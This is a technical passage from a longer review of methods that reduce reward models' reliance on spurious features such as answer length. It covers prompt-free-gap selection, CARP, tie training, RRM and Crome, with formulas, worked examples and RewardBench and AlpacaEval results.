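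The size of the prompt-free gap depends heavily on $p$. In the example, equal weights give a prompt-free gap of 1.84, but $p = 0.8$ gives about 3.56 and leaves only 0.44 as prompt-related. At $p = 1$ the entire gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues defend this as a pessimistic estimate, arguing that when a preference is seen under only one prompt, no other prompt can confirm that it is prompt-related.

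Exact likelihoods would often put almost all of the weight on the original prompt, unless the dataset contained near-duplicates of it. For example, if two 200-token answers were each 10% less likely per token under another prompt, that prompt's weight would be multiplied by $0.9^{400}$, or about $5\times10^{-19}$. The fixed weights therefore save computation and also keep the other prompts' weights from becoming negligible. The paper doesn't report the values of $p$ or $K$ used for its results.

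### Which pairs enter the batch

The prompt-free gap decides which pairs the reward model trains on at each step. The threshold starts at zero, and one step runs as follows:

1. Draw a pair from the dataset and compute its prompt-free gap with the current reward model.
2. If the gap is below the threshold, put the pair in the batch. Otherwise, return it to the dataset.
3. Repeat until the batch is full, then update the reward model on the batch with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.
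4. Take all the prompt-free gaps computed during the step, including those of returned pairs, and divide them into two clusters with K-means. Record the boundary between the clusters.
5. Set the new threshold to $\alpha$ times the old one plus $1-\alpha$ times the boundary.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the step produces gaps of −0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 1.9 and 2.4. The three pairs with the lowest gaps enter the batch. The cluster means are −0.13 and 2.15, so the boundary is about 1.0, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ the threshold moves to 0.55. The threshold is a moving average because prompt-free gaps vary widely between batches and their scale changes during training.

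Pairs that fail the test can be tested again later, when the reward model may score them differently. Each pair can be tested only a limited number of times, or the procedure could cycle endlessly through pairs with large gaps. The paper offers two versions, one that returns a failed pair immediately and another that holds it back until the next pass through the data.

A negative prompt-free gap means that the part of the reward that ignores the prompt is higher for the rejected answer. Training on such a pair is useful because it either strengthens the prompt-related part or weakens this mistaken preference. When both gaps are large and positive, the factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is close to zero, so the update would do little. When the prompt-free gap is large and positive but the prompt-related gap is small, the model already ranks the pair correctly mostly for reasons unrelated to the prompt,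 and another update may reinforce them.

The procedure keeps or postpones whole pairs. A pair that enters the batch contributes

$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\,\Delta r_1 + \nabla_\theta\,\Delta r_2\big),$$

which is its full Bradley-Terry gradient, so nothing stops the update from going mostly into the prompt-free part. The threshold also applies only to the prompt-free gap, and a pair can pass with hardly any prompt-related gap.

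Splitting the gradient itself is possible in principle. Differentiating the equation for $\Delta r_2$ gives a weighted average of the gap's gradients under all $K$ prompts. In the example with gaps of 4, 1 and 1, the weights are 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41, so the gradient of the first prompt's prompt-related gap is 0.82 times its own gradient minus 0.41 times each of the others. Training on this gradient would require backpropagation through every mismatched prompt and would make the exact split part of the objective. Mao and colleagues don't trust the additive split enough to use the prompt-related reward directly as a score, but a filter only needs it to put pairs in roughly the right order.

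The selection changes the average gradient. Once a model has begun to reward length, pairs with a longer chosen answer have larger prompt-free gaps and tend to be replaced in the batch by pairs with a shorter chosen answer. Even if nobody has identified length as a problem, the average length difference in the batch shrinks, and with it the mean spurious bias in Moya and colleagues' theory.

### Two datasets with a planted shortcut

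Mao and colleagues first tried the method on SHP, a public preference dataset built from Reddit threads. They kept every pair in which the chosen answer was longer and added a quarter as many in which it was shorter, so the longer answer was the chosen one in 80% of pairs. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs, with and without selection.

Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for pairs with a longer chosen answer and fell for the others. With selection, the prompt-free gap stayed near zero for both groups while the prompt-related gap grew. Average RewardBench accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, with a standard deviation of about one point over three seeds. Most of the gain came from Chat (78.0% to 86.8%) and Safety (36.4% to 45.1%). Chat Hard barely moved, from 29.8% to 31.1%, which is far below chance. The plots are better evidence about length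 than these scores, because RewardBench doesn't hold content fixed while length varies.

In the adversarial experiment, the team copied a random half of the SHP pairs, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in each copy, and added an instruction to its prompt that justified the new label. The instruction asked for the shortest possible response if the original winner was longer, and for the longest possible one otherwise. A reward that ignores the prompt can't learn from a pair and its reversed copy together, because their combined loss is lowest when both answers get the same score.

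Ordinary training on the mixture gave a RewardBench average of 46.4%. Selection gave 51.6%, slightly below the 52.0% from ordinary training on the original pairs alone, but the difference is within the variation between seeds. Selection evidently protected the model from the added pairs, even though their labels depend on the prompt more clearly than any others in the dataset. According to Mao and colleagues, the length instructions were easy for the reward model to fit, and it developed a preference for the originally rejected answers regardless of the prompt, so the procedure prioritised the original pairs, which were harder. Selection therefore depends on how the current model ranks a pair, and a pair whose label depends on the prompt may not be selected. RewardBench doesn't measure whether the resulting model follows length instructions.

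### Results on ordinary preference data

For a more realistic test, Mao and colleagues trained two larger models using 300,000 pairs from the RLHFlow collection of about 700,000. They compared selection with ordinary training and with RRM, a method that adds constructed pairs to the data. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Base model | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
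|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 93 | 50 | 67 | 78 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | RRM | 95 | 56 | 75 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B | Selective | 96 | 59 | 81 | 89 | 82 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 90 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | RRM | 94 | 52 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | Selective | 94 | 56 | 69 | 81 | 75 |

The averages have standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, so a gain of 9 or 10 points over ordinary training isn't noise. On the smaller SHP dataset, the 8B model went from 63% to 72%, compared with 67% for RRM.

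The size of the gain is less certain, because the ordinary baseline looks weak. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in the ordinary way on 70,000 pairs from the same collection. It averaged 75.5% on RewardBench, while the baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on four times as much data, averaged 72%. The base models differ, but some of the 10-point gain may be due to poor training settings for the baseline.

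Mao and colleagues also don't report a comparison with training on pairs with small total reward gaps. They describe this option as a way to concentrate on pairs that the model can't yet rank, and their own method reduces to it at $p = 1$. In the length-biased data, it would also favour pairs with a shorter chosen answer. Without that baseline or the value of $p$, it's hard to tell how much the decomposition adds beyond training on difficult pairs.

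The published ablations test different threshold settings. With the 8B model and SHP data, K-means and Otsu's method (another way to cut values into two groups) both averaged 72% on RewardBench with $\alpha = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, they averaged 71% and 70%, respectively. Mao and colleagues used these results to pick the best setting, which may inflate the final scores slightly, though even the worst setting beat ordinary training by 7 points.

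The test of whether a better reward model produced a better policy used the reward models trained on SHP rather than those trained on 300,000 pairs. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model picked the best of 4 or 32 answers from Llama 3 8B. For DPO, it picked the best and worst of that model's answers to each prompt to form the training pairs. AlpacaEval-2 then used a language model to compare the policy's answers with those of a reference model. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, followed by the raw win rate.

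| Reward model | DPO | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5 / 38.8 | 33.2 / 42.5 | 35.8 / 45.1 |
| RRM | 39.5 / 40.9 | 35.3 / 38.4 | 41.1 / 44.9 |
| Selective | 40.6 / 42.3 | 38.5 / 45.0 | 44.7 / 48.3 |

With the ordinary reward model, the raw win rate is 8 to 9 points higher than the length-controlled one, which suggests that length accounts for part of the model's success. With selection, the gap is 1.7 points after DPO and 3.6 in best-of-32, but still 6.5 in best-of-4. Under DPO, selection's lead over RRM is within the variation between seeds. Selection also raised scores on MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations out of 10, from 7.83 to 8.44 on the first turn and from 6.51 to 8.03 on the second. RRM scored 8.35 and 7.46. None of these experiments used PPO, which can move a policy much further from its starting point.

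The method needs more scoring than ordinary training, though no second reward model. Mao and colleagues report that each run finished within 12 hours on eight A100 processors, but give no time for ordinary training. Scoring two answers under $K$ prompts takes $2K$ forward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so an ordinary update on one pair takes the equivalent of about 6 forward passes. If $K = 4$ and half of the pairs pass the threshold, each pair in the batch takes 16 forward passes to find and the equivalent of 6 to train on, or about 3.7 times the compute of an ordinary update. The binary search adds almost no compute because it reuses the same scores.

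RewardBench tests prompt dependence only indirectly. *RMGAP* (2026) tests it more directly, using four answers in different styles and a separate prompt written to suit each. In one case, a terse formal definition of armed robbery is matched with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for a workshop explanation for teenagers. A prompt-free reward ranks the four answers in the same order every time, so it can't rank the right one first for all four prompts. The Skywork reward models had average scores between 64.7 and 70.0, which leaves room for a method of this kind to show an improvement.

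### Quality that does not depend on the prompt

A prompt-free feature need not be spurious, though Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap as prejudice. Garbled sentences and gratuitous insults make a response worse whatever the user asked. Factual correctness can also be prompt-free. The sentence that describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of entanglement is wrong under every prompt, and a good reward model should score it lower under nearly all of them.

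The procedure postpones a pair only once the model has learned a prompt-free gap larger than the current threshold. By then the model already ranks the pair's answers correctly, unless the prompt shifts the reward toward the other answer. Because the procedure never subtracts the prompt-free reward from the score, fluency should keep some influence, though perhaps less than it deserves.

Benchmark accuracy on safety was higher than with ordinary training in all five comparisons. It rose from 67% to 81% and from 60% to 69% on the 300,000 pairs, from 46% to 61% and from 45% to 52% on SHP, and from 36.4% to 45.1% on the length-biased data. Chat accuracy also improved in all five.

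The safety scores are weaker evidence against the objection than they seem. RewardBench's safety section includes dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that resemble them. Whether a refusal is preferred therefore depends on the prompt, so a method that strengthens prompt-related preferences should do well. A harder test would use answers that are abusive or false under any prompt and check how the size of the reward gap changes. RM-Bench's chat pairs, which contain inserted factual errors, would work for the false answers, but the paper doesn't use them.

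Mao and colleagues stress that their method is limited by its assumption that prompt-free and prompt-related rewards add together. If the two combine in some other way, the estimated parts won't match the true ones. They simulated a reward that multiplies the two, with the answer's length as the prompt-free factor. Most pairs with a shorter chosen answer still got the lower estimated prompt-free gaps, as the selection requires, but some didn't. They tested only this ordering and didn't train a reward model with it. The method also leaves out DPO's implicit rewards, because the log-probability ratios become unstable for mismatched prompts and answers.

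### Rewarding answers that reveal the prompt

Lu and colleagues address the same problem with CARP, a method that measures how well a simple decoder can reconstruct the prompt from an answer. An answer that addresses the request should contain information about it, while padding and flattery should not.

The method first converts each answer into a sparse list of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents text by a small number of active features, here 192. A linear decoder then uses these features to predict the prompt's embedding, taken from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. The squared error, $s(x,y)$, is low when the answer makes the prompt easy to recover. The team trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. What the four answers have in common should reflect the prompt, and their individual quirks should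 average out. The supporting theory assumes that an answer's embedding is the sum of an intent part and an artefact part, and that the artefact part is independent of the prompt. This independence is doubtful for something like length, since hard questions tend to get long answers.

On 300 test pairs, the chosen answer had a lower reconstruction error than a padded or flattering rewrite of itself 87.7% of the time. When training used only one answer per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, and using four times as many such prompts raised it only to 83.3%. The chosen answer had a lower error than the rejected answer only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues present this as proof that the signal is complementary to human preferences. It also means that reconstruction error is almost no help in telling which of two real answers is better.

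The error enters the loss as an offset:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta + k\,(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

At a reward gap of 1 with no offset, the factor in front of the ordinary gradient is 0.27. If the chosen answer has the lower error and the offset is −2, the factor rises to 0.73. With an offset of +2, it falls to 0.05. Lu and colleagues show that the best-fitting reward under this loss is the ordinary one minus $k$ times the error. CARP therefore adds a preference for lower error to the score, which selection by prompt-free gap does not do.

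The published settings make the offset very large. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about tacos has an error of 0.7713 and its padded rewrite has an error of 0.7767. With the $k$ of 64,000 used for the larger model, the difference of 0.0054 becomes an offset of about 346, whereas reward gaps are usually a few points. Unless the training code rescales the errors, CARP would therefore act much like a method for selecting pairs. A pair would get nearly the largest possible update, however confident the model already is, if its chosen answer had a slightly lower error than the rejected one, and almost no update if the error were slightly higher.

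CARP makes an exception for safety. A refusal of a dangerous request contains little of the request, so its error is high. When the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than 0.005, CARP drops the offset and uses the ordinary loss. This applies to about 7% of the training pairs.

| Base model | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
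| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 97.8 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CARP | 96.9 | 59.0 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 74.5 |

RewardBench accuracy improved on Chat Hard and Reasoning, but fell on Chat and Safety for both models. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ based on its RewardBench results. On the smaller model, RRM's weighted average was 75.5%, slightly higher than CARP's.

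The results depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, which no pair exceeds, the smaller model's safety accuracy was 65.7%, about 18 points below ordinary training, and its unweighted average was 69.7% against 75.5%. With a threshold of 0, the offset can only strengthen updates, and the average was 76.6%, the same as with the chosen setting. The benefit seems to come from giving extra weight to pairs whose chosen answer reveals more of the prompt. Suppressing many of the remaining pairs hurt accuracy well beyond safety.

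Tests with rewritten answers support the claim about style more directly. Lu and colleagues compared long and short versions of the same answer, where 50% would mean no preference. The ordinary 9B model scored 24.6% and the CARP model 48.0%. When both versions were long but one drifted off topic, the ordinary model ranked the on-topic one higher 50.0% of the time and the CARP model 64.2%. In best-of-8 sampling on AlpacaEval-2, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and shortened the average answer from 1,667 to 1,611 characters.

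The decoder takes less than an hour to train on one consumer graphics card and stays fixed afterwards, so a developer can compute the errors once before reward training starts. CARP therefore takes less compute to run than repeated scoring under other prompts, but it needs a separate language model and autoencoder to produce the features. Lu and colleagues also warn that a factually wrong answer can have a low error because it is on topic.

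The two definitions of prompt dependence treat refusals differently. "I can't help with that" reveals almost nothing about the request, so CARP penalises it unless the threshold prevents this. Under Mao and colleagues' definition, the same refusal can have a large prompt-related reward, because it is the better answer to a dangerous request but the worse answer to a harmless one.

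## Adding constructed pairs: ties and controlled rewrites

Selection by prompt-free gap and CARP both change how much existing preference pairs count. Developers can also construct new pairs in which a spurious feature doesn't predict the winner. The simplest kind is a tie, which pairs two equally good answers to the same prompt that differ in something irrelevant, such as length or tone. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data as ordinary preference pairs, using a coin flip to label one answer as chosen. This method, which they call tie training, needs no change to the loss function.

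In the length-only model, the longer answer won 60% of the training pairs and the fitted weight was 0.41. Suppose a developer adds one tie for every ordinary pair, and the two answers in each tie differ in length. The longer answer wins half of the ties and therefore 55% of all pairs, so the weight falls to $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. With three ties per ordinary pair, the longer answer wins 52.5% of all pairs and the weight is 0.10. The weight would reach zero only in a training set made entirely of ties, which would contain no information about quality.

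### What a tie does to the weights

Write $m$ for the reward gap between a tie's two answers, taken in either order. Averaged over the coin flip, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m).$$

The loss on a tie is lowest when the reward difference $m$ is 0, and its slope in $m$ is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. In a linear reward model, an exact tie has no difference in core features, so $m$ depends only on the spurious weights $\theta_s$ and the difference $d$ in spurious features. The gradient for the core weights is therefore zero, and the gradient for the spurious weights is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)\,d$.

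The toy reward model has a weight of 0.5 on correctness and 1 on length. If two tied answers are equally correct and their lengths differ by 2, their rewards also differ by 2. If the coin flip picks the longer answer as the winner, a step with learning rate 1 raises the length weight by only 0.24, because the model already gave that result a high probability. If it picks the shorter answer, the step lowers the length weight by 1.76. On average, the length weight falls by 0.76, and the correctness weight stays at 0.5 either way.

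The same reasoning extends the earlier formula for the fitted spurious weight. Suppose there are $r$ ties for every ordinary pair, and $t$ is the average squared difference in the spurious feature between tied answers. For one core and one spurious feature, the small-gap approximation gives

$$\theta_s = \frac{2\,(a\,\mu_s - k\,\mu_c)}{a(b + rt) - k^2}.$$

Ties increase the denominator but leave the mean spurious bias and leakage in the numerator unchanged. They therefore shrink a spurious weight of either sign without reversing it, and leave a zero weight at zero. The table shows the example cases with correctness and length after adding one tie per ordinary pair, with $t = 1$.

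| What annotators reward | Model's inputs | Correctness and length weights, no ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Both | 0.40 and 0 | 0.40 and 0 |
| Correctness | Length only | n/a and 0.20 | n/a and 0.10 |
| Correctness and length | Both | 0.33 and 0.13 | 0.37 and 0.06 |
| Correctness and brevity | Both | 0.53 and −0.27 | 0.46 and −0.11 |

The ties also change the optimal correctness weight, but only indirectly. As the length weight shrinks, the correctness weight moves toward 0.40, the value it would have if length weren't an input. In a simulation with five core and five spurious features, Moya and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of ties and ordinary pairs closed about 80% of the distance to that value.

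Ties have a drawback when length is the model's only input. Longer answers were more often correct in those data. Halving the weight on length protects the model if this correlation later reverses, but makes its predictions less confident while the correlation lasts.

Ties with a larger contrast reduce the spurious weight more. If the average squared difference in ties is five times that in ordinary pairs, the formula limits the remaining spurious weight to at most 64% of its original size when ties make up 10% of the training set, 32% when they make up 30%, and 17% when they make up half. Simulations with this ratio matched the predicted curve. With several spurious features, the theorem only guarantees that a weighted measure of their overall size doesn't grow, and it requires a further regularity condition.

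### Finding ties, and judges who misjudge them

If a developer knows which feature is spurious, they can construct a tie by changing that feature in an answer. If they only suspect that certain features are spurious, such as verbosity and formatting, they can vary each of them while keeping the content the same. Developers can also keep pairs that annotators rate as equally good, which gives ties without anyone having to identify a spurious feature. These ties reduce the reward model's weight on any feature that differs between the tied answers, but have no direct effect on features that never differ between them.

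Someone who knows that length is the problem could instead add pairs in which the shorter answer is better. These pairs correct the length weight faster than ties do, but they can push it below zero. Adding one such pair for every ordinary pair would lower the longer answer's win rate to 30% and the length weight to −0.85, so the model would penalise length more strongly than it had rewarded it. Ties don't cause this overshoot, because their gradient vanishes when the weight reaches zero.

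Tied answers don't have to be exactly equal in correctness. If those in the third row of the table also differ in correctness at random, with an average squared difference of 0.1, the weights become 0.33 on correctness and 0.07 on length, only slightly worse than with exact ties. The random differences act like label noise and shrink the correctness weight a little. In a similar simulation by Moya and colleagues, the ties' spurious variance was 50 times their core variance. Ties still suppressed the spurious weights and brought the core weights closer to their uncontaminated values.

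A judge's systematic errors do more harm. Suppose a judge values one unit of length as much as 0.2 units of correctness. When this judge calls two answers equally good, the longer one is slightly worse. Training on such ties pulls the reward model toward scoring these answers equally, and so moves its length weight toward 0.2 times its correctness weight, which matches the judge's bias, and no further.

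Tie training can still help if the judge who picks the ties is more careful than the annotators who labelled the ordinary pairs. For example, if the hurried annotators valued length at 0.5 and the judge values it at 0.2, the ties pull the model's value for length toward 0.2. They can't correct an error that the judge shares, such as trusting a confident answer whose mistake nobody can spot.

The coin flip keeps the judge's bias out of the labels in these close cases, so the bias can only affect which pairs count as ties. If the same judge picked the winners instead, its bias would often decide the result, and the longer response would tend to win.

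### Experiments with tie training

In Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment, accuracy on test data with the shortcut's correlation reversed rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training set. The simulated annotators are so noisy that even perfect knowledge of quality would predict only about 73% of their choices. If the test labels are equally noisy, 70% is close to the best possible score. Ties hardly helped with small training sets, where estimation error dominated.

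In the hotel experiment, Moya and colleagues added enough ties to make up 30% of the training set. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal utility. In informative ties, one hotel got the most attractive values for all the spurious attributes, such as a new building and a large lobby, and the other got the least attractive ones. In non-informative ties, these attributes followed utility as they did in the ordinary pairs, so they barely differed between the two hotels. Two more runs mixed both kinds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

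| Training data | Correlations as in training | Correlations absent | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With ties, 10% informative | 90.8 | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| With ties, 25% informative | 89.4 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| With informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The comparison between kinds of tie matters because every model trained with ties also saw more data than the ordinary one. On reversed correlations, informative ties scored about 10 points higher than non-informative ones with the same amount of data, which supports the theory. But when correlations were absent, the two kinds differed by only one point, and either kind gave most of the improvement over ordinary training. According to the theory, ties with hardly any spurious contrast should do very little. Moya and colleagues attribute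 their benefit to weak regularisation from the random labels. Extra training steps are another possible cause.

The model with informative ties also did better when the correlations were reversed than when they were absent. A model that ignored the spurious attributes should do about equally well on both tests. The model with informative ties may therefore have learned a slight preference for old buildings and small lobbies, which would help only on the reversed test.

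A separate sweep varied the share of ties in the training set across five random seeds. Accuracy on reversed correlations rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the set, and to 86.4% when they made up half. Half of this gain came from adding about 560 ties to 5,000 ordinary pairs. The standard deviation between seeds fell from 2.9 to 0.9 points.

### Choosing which ties to add

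A tie has no effect on training if the model already scores both answers equally, because its gradient, $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)\,d$, is then zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues use this to choose a few effective ties from a larger pool. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and use it to score every tie in the pool. They then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

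They measure the model's reliance on spurious features by spurious energy, $E$, the average squared contribution of those features to the reward gap before scaling by $\beta$. A tie's influence is the rate at which adding it to the training data lowers $E$. For the $j$-th tie, with $N$ ordinary pairs and $\beta = 1$,

$$A_j = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_s E^{\top} K_s^{-1} g_j, \qquad g_j = \tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m_j}{2}\right) d_j .$$

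Here $\nabla_s E$ is the gradient of the energy with respect to the spurious weights, and $K_s$ is the curvature of the ordinary training loss in those weights once the core weights have readjusted. The curvature appears because changing the spurious weights to fit a tie raises the loss on the ordinary pairs.

In the length-only model with 100 pairs, $E$ is the squared weight, 0.1644. A tie whose answers differ by one unit of length has a predicted influence of 0.0034, and refitting with the tie included lowers $E$ by 0.0033. A tie with twice the length difference has almost four times the influence, because both $d$ and the resulting gap are larger.

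To first order, influences add, so the best set of $k$ ties is the $k$ with the largest influence. This approximation gets worse as the set grows, because training on one tie reduces the gap in similar ones. Some ties have negative influence, because when several spurious features are correlated, reducing one weight can increase reliance on another. In linear simulations, predicted influence had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign for 99.8% of single ties, including all those it predicted would increase reliance.

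Computing influence exactly requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. For neural networks, the method estimates the energy from a separate set of ties and approximates the curvature from 1,000 ordinary pairs. It also needs a gradient for every tie in the pool. Ranking ties by the absolute reward gap $|m_j|$ takes less computation, because the model's scores already provide the gap. Moya and colleagues call this pure margin selection.

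Ranking ties by the size of their gap, $|m_j|$, is justified if the differences $d_j$ across the pool are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, with covariance proportional to the second-moment matrix of the spurious differences in ordinary pairs. Given only its gap, a tie's expected influence is then $|m_j|\tanh(|m_j|/2)$ times a positive constant shared by all ties. This grows with $|m_j|$, so no other rule that uses only the gaps has a higher expected first-order reduction in energy. A larger gap means a stronger gradient and, under the Gaussian assumption, one that is more likely to point in a useful direction. Ties in a real pool may vary features in other combinations, and the gap could then be a poor guide to the gradient's direction.

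The experiments compared selected ties with ties drawn at random from the same pool. They included the synthetic settings, a new version of the hotel task, and a task in which the preferred answer is always the safe response and usually has more blue-diamond emojis. A tie in this last task pairs the safe response with a copy of it with all the diamonds removed. The table shows how many ties pure margin selection needed to match or beat a larger random set when the spurious correlations reversed.

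| Setting | Pool | Selected ties | Random ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 500 | 100 | about 300 |
| Neural network | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Llama 1B, hotels | 2,000 | 300 | 750 |
| Llama 1B, emojis | 2,000 | 500 | 750 |
| Qwen3 4B, hotels | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3 4B, emojis | 2,000 | 500 | 750 |

With 500 ties, Llama scored 92.1% on reversed hotel data with selected ties and 74.6% with random ones. On the emoji task, it scored 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively. The ranking that needs less compute did about as well as estimated influence in most settings and better for Llama on the emoji task. The Qwen results come from a single seed.

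Selecting ties saves little computation. On the hotel task with Llama, using 300 ties instead of 750 shrinks a training set of 5,750 pairs by less than 8%, and scoring the ties requires a model already trained on the 5,000 ordinary pairs. A developer who has just discovered a bias in a finished model already has that model, so scoring the pool takes little extra computation. Anyone starting from scratch needs an extra training run, which uses more computation than selection saves. Selection could also save human effort if people have to verify each tie before training.

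A model can improve on reversed data by learning the shortcut backwards, so *Selective Tie Learning* includes a test in which the spurious features carry no information. After training on all 2,000 hotel ties, Llama scored 95.8% on this test and 95.3% on the reversed one, as expected of a model that ignores the spurious fields. On emojis, the scores were 84.0% and 75.5%, so the model still relied somewhat on the spurious features. Accuracy on data resembling the training set barely changed for hotels but fell from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis.

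The better starting point for the second training run also depends on the number of ties. With only 100 ties, continuing from the biased model gave 67.3% accuracy on reversed hotel data, against 55.9% for starting afresh. With all 2,000 ties, the fresh start reached 95.3% and continuation only 80.2%. Continuation also made the model more sensitive to the spurious fields. The average squared reward gap between tied hotels rose from 27.4 to 32.8, while the fresh start reduced it to 0.5. Yet continuation raised accuracy on both shifted tests, so a developer who checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had reduced the model's reliance on these fields.

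### RRM's answers from other prompts

These ties all came from synthetic features or from simple edits to hotel profiles and emojis. Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues introduced an earlier method, RRM, in 2024 that needs no editing and no list of spurious features. As Moya and colleagues describe it, RRM takes two answers written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. For a prompt about boiling an egg, a long answer about tax law and a short one about volcanoes are equally useless, so the reward model shouldn't score the long one higher. RRM uses soft labels, which give each answer in a tied pair a 0.5 probability of being preferred, instead of picking a winner at random.

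RRM reduces the reward model's reliance on cues that don't depend on the prompt, which is also the aim of Mao and colleagues' selection method. In the earlier example of a pair with reward gaps of 4, 1 and 1 under three prompts, RRM would add the pair under the two wrong prompts and train those gaps toward zero. Selection would instead postpone the pair if its prompt-free gap was too large. In the earlier RewardBench comparisons, RRM gained about half as much as selection on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and did slightly better than CARP on the smaller Gemma model.

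RRM's ties can also train the reward model to ignore real differences in quality. Suppose one of the off-topic answers is fluent and accurate and the other is garbled and false. Most people would prefer the first, but the tie label trains the reward model to score them equally. In the linear theory, the two answers differ in core features, so the gradient also acts on the core weights. The guarantees for exact ties don't cover this case, and *Selective Tie Learning* includes no experiments with RRM's ties.

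### Crome's rewrites of one quality at a time

RRM uses constructed ties to train the reward model on which differences to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines such ties with new pairs that show which differences should count. Its method, Crome, first prompts a strong language model to list the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The rest of the procedure uses this list and never needs a list of spurious attributes.

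Crome constructs two kinds of pairs:

- Causal pairs consist of an answer and a rewrite that changes one quality attribute. If the answer is good on that attribute, the language model writes a degraded version and the original wins. If it is poor, the model writes an improved version, which wins after a check.
- Neutral pairs consist of two answers placed under an unrelated question, with a tie label. The answers come from both the original data and the causal pairs.

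Each causal pair also appears as a neutral pair, labelled a tie under an unrelated question, because rewrites rarely change only the intended attribute. Suppose the language model makes an answer one unit clearer and one unit longer. In a toy reward model with weights starting at zero on clarity and length, one step on this pair with learning rate 1 raises both weights to 0.5. Under the unrelated question, assume clarity no longer counts but length still adds 0.5 to the score gap. A step on the tie then lowers the length weight to 0.38 and leaves the clarity weight at 0.5. Repeating both kinds of step trains the model to reward clarity when it serves the question and to give less weight to length.

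The training targets are a win probability of 1 for original and causal pairs, and 0.5 for neutral ones. With cross-entropy as the loss, these targets give

$$-\sum_{\text{original, causal}} \log\sigma(\Delta)\; -\; \tfrac12\sum_{\text{neutral}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The second sum is the tie loss from above, so a soft label and a fair coin flip have the same average gradient. The coin flip adds noise, but it works with training code that accepts only winners and losers.

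Before training, Crome filters the constructed pairs with a reward model trained on the original data, keeping those that the model gets wrong or scores with low confidence. For neutral pairs, the model is wrong when it gives one answer a clearly higher score, so the filter resembles pure margin selection.

Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raises average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points over the baselines (one line of their introduction gives 4.5). The largest gains by category are 13.2 points on Safety and 7.2 on Reasoning. They also report that Crome is more robust on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model keeps its ranking when the inputs are reworded without changing their meaning. In best-of-N sampling, Crome improved on the baselines at every N they tried, on RewardBench prompts, the safety benchmark WildGuardTest and GSM8K's school mathematics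 problems.

These gains don't all measure the removal of bias. Unlike a tie, each causal pair contains a strong language model's view of what makes an answer better or worse, so a reward model trained on thousands of them should get better at judging safety and reasoning even if its style bias stays the same. RewardBench can't separate the two effects, so the results on reWordBench are more relevant to robustness. Best-of-N sampling is also a useful test, because a larger N gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer with some rare feature that it overrates.

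### When a rewrite changes more than it should

Controlled rewrites rest on the assumption that the rewriting model changes only what the developer asked it to change. Srivastava and colleagues call their rewrites imperfect approximations and accept that some spurious attributes may change along with the intended one. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues say that validating quality-preserving edits is one of the steps still needed before the method can handle natural preference data.

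A tie can create a new bias if the rewrite has damaged quality. Suppose a developer makes ties by shortening answers, and the rewriting model drops useful content, so that each unit of length removed also removes half a unit of correctness. In the first row of the earlier table, the reward model had weights of 0.40 on correctness and 0 on length. Adding one damaged tie for every ordinary pair leaves the correctness weight at 0.40 but moves the length weight to −0.10. Because the two versions are labelled equally good, the model has to offset the longer version's extra correctness by penalising its length, which gives it a bias toward short answers.

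Small random differences in quality had much less effect in the earlier calculation. The harm here arises because the change in style always comes with a loss of quality. Shortening an answer tends to remove content, and making it more polite may make it vaguer, so rewrites probably produce this kind of error often.

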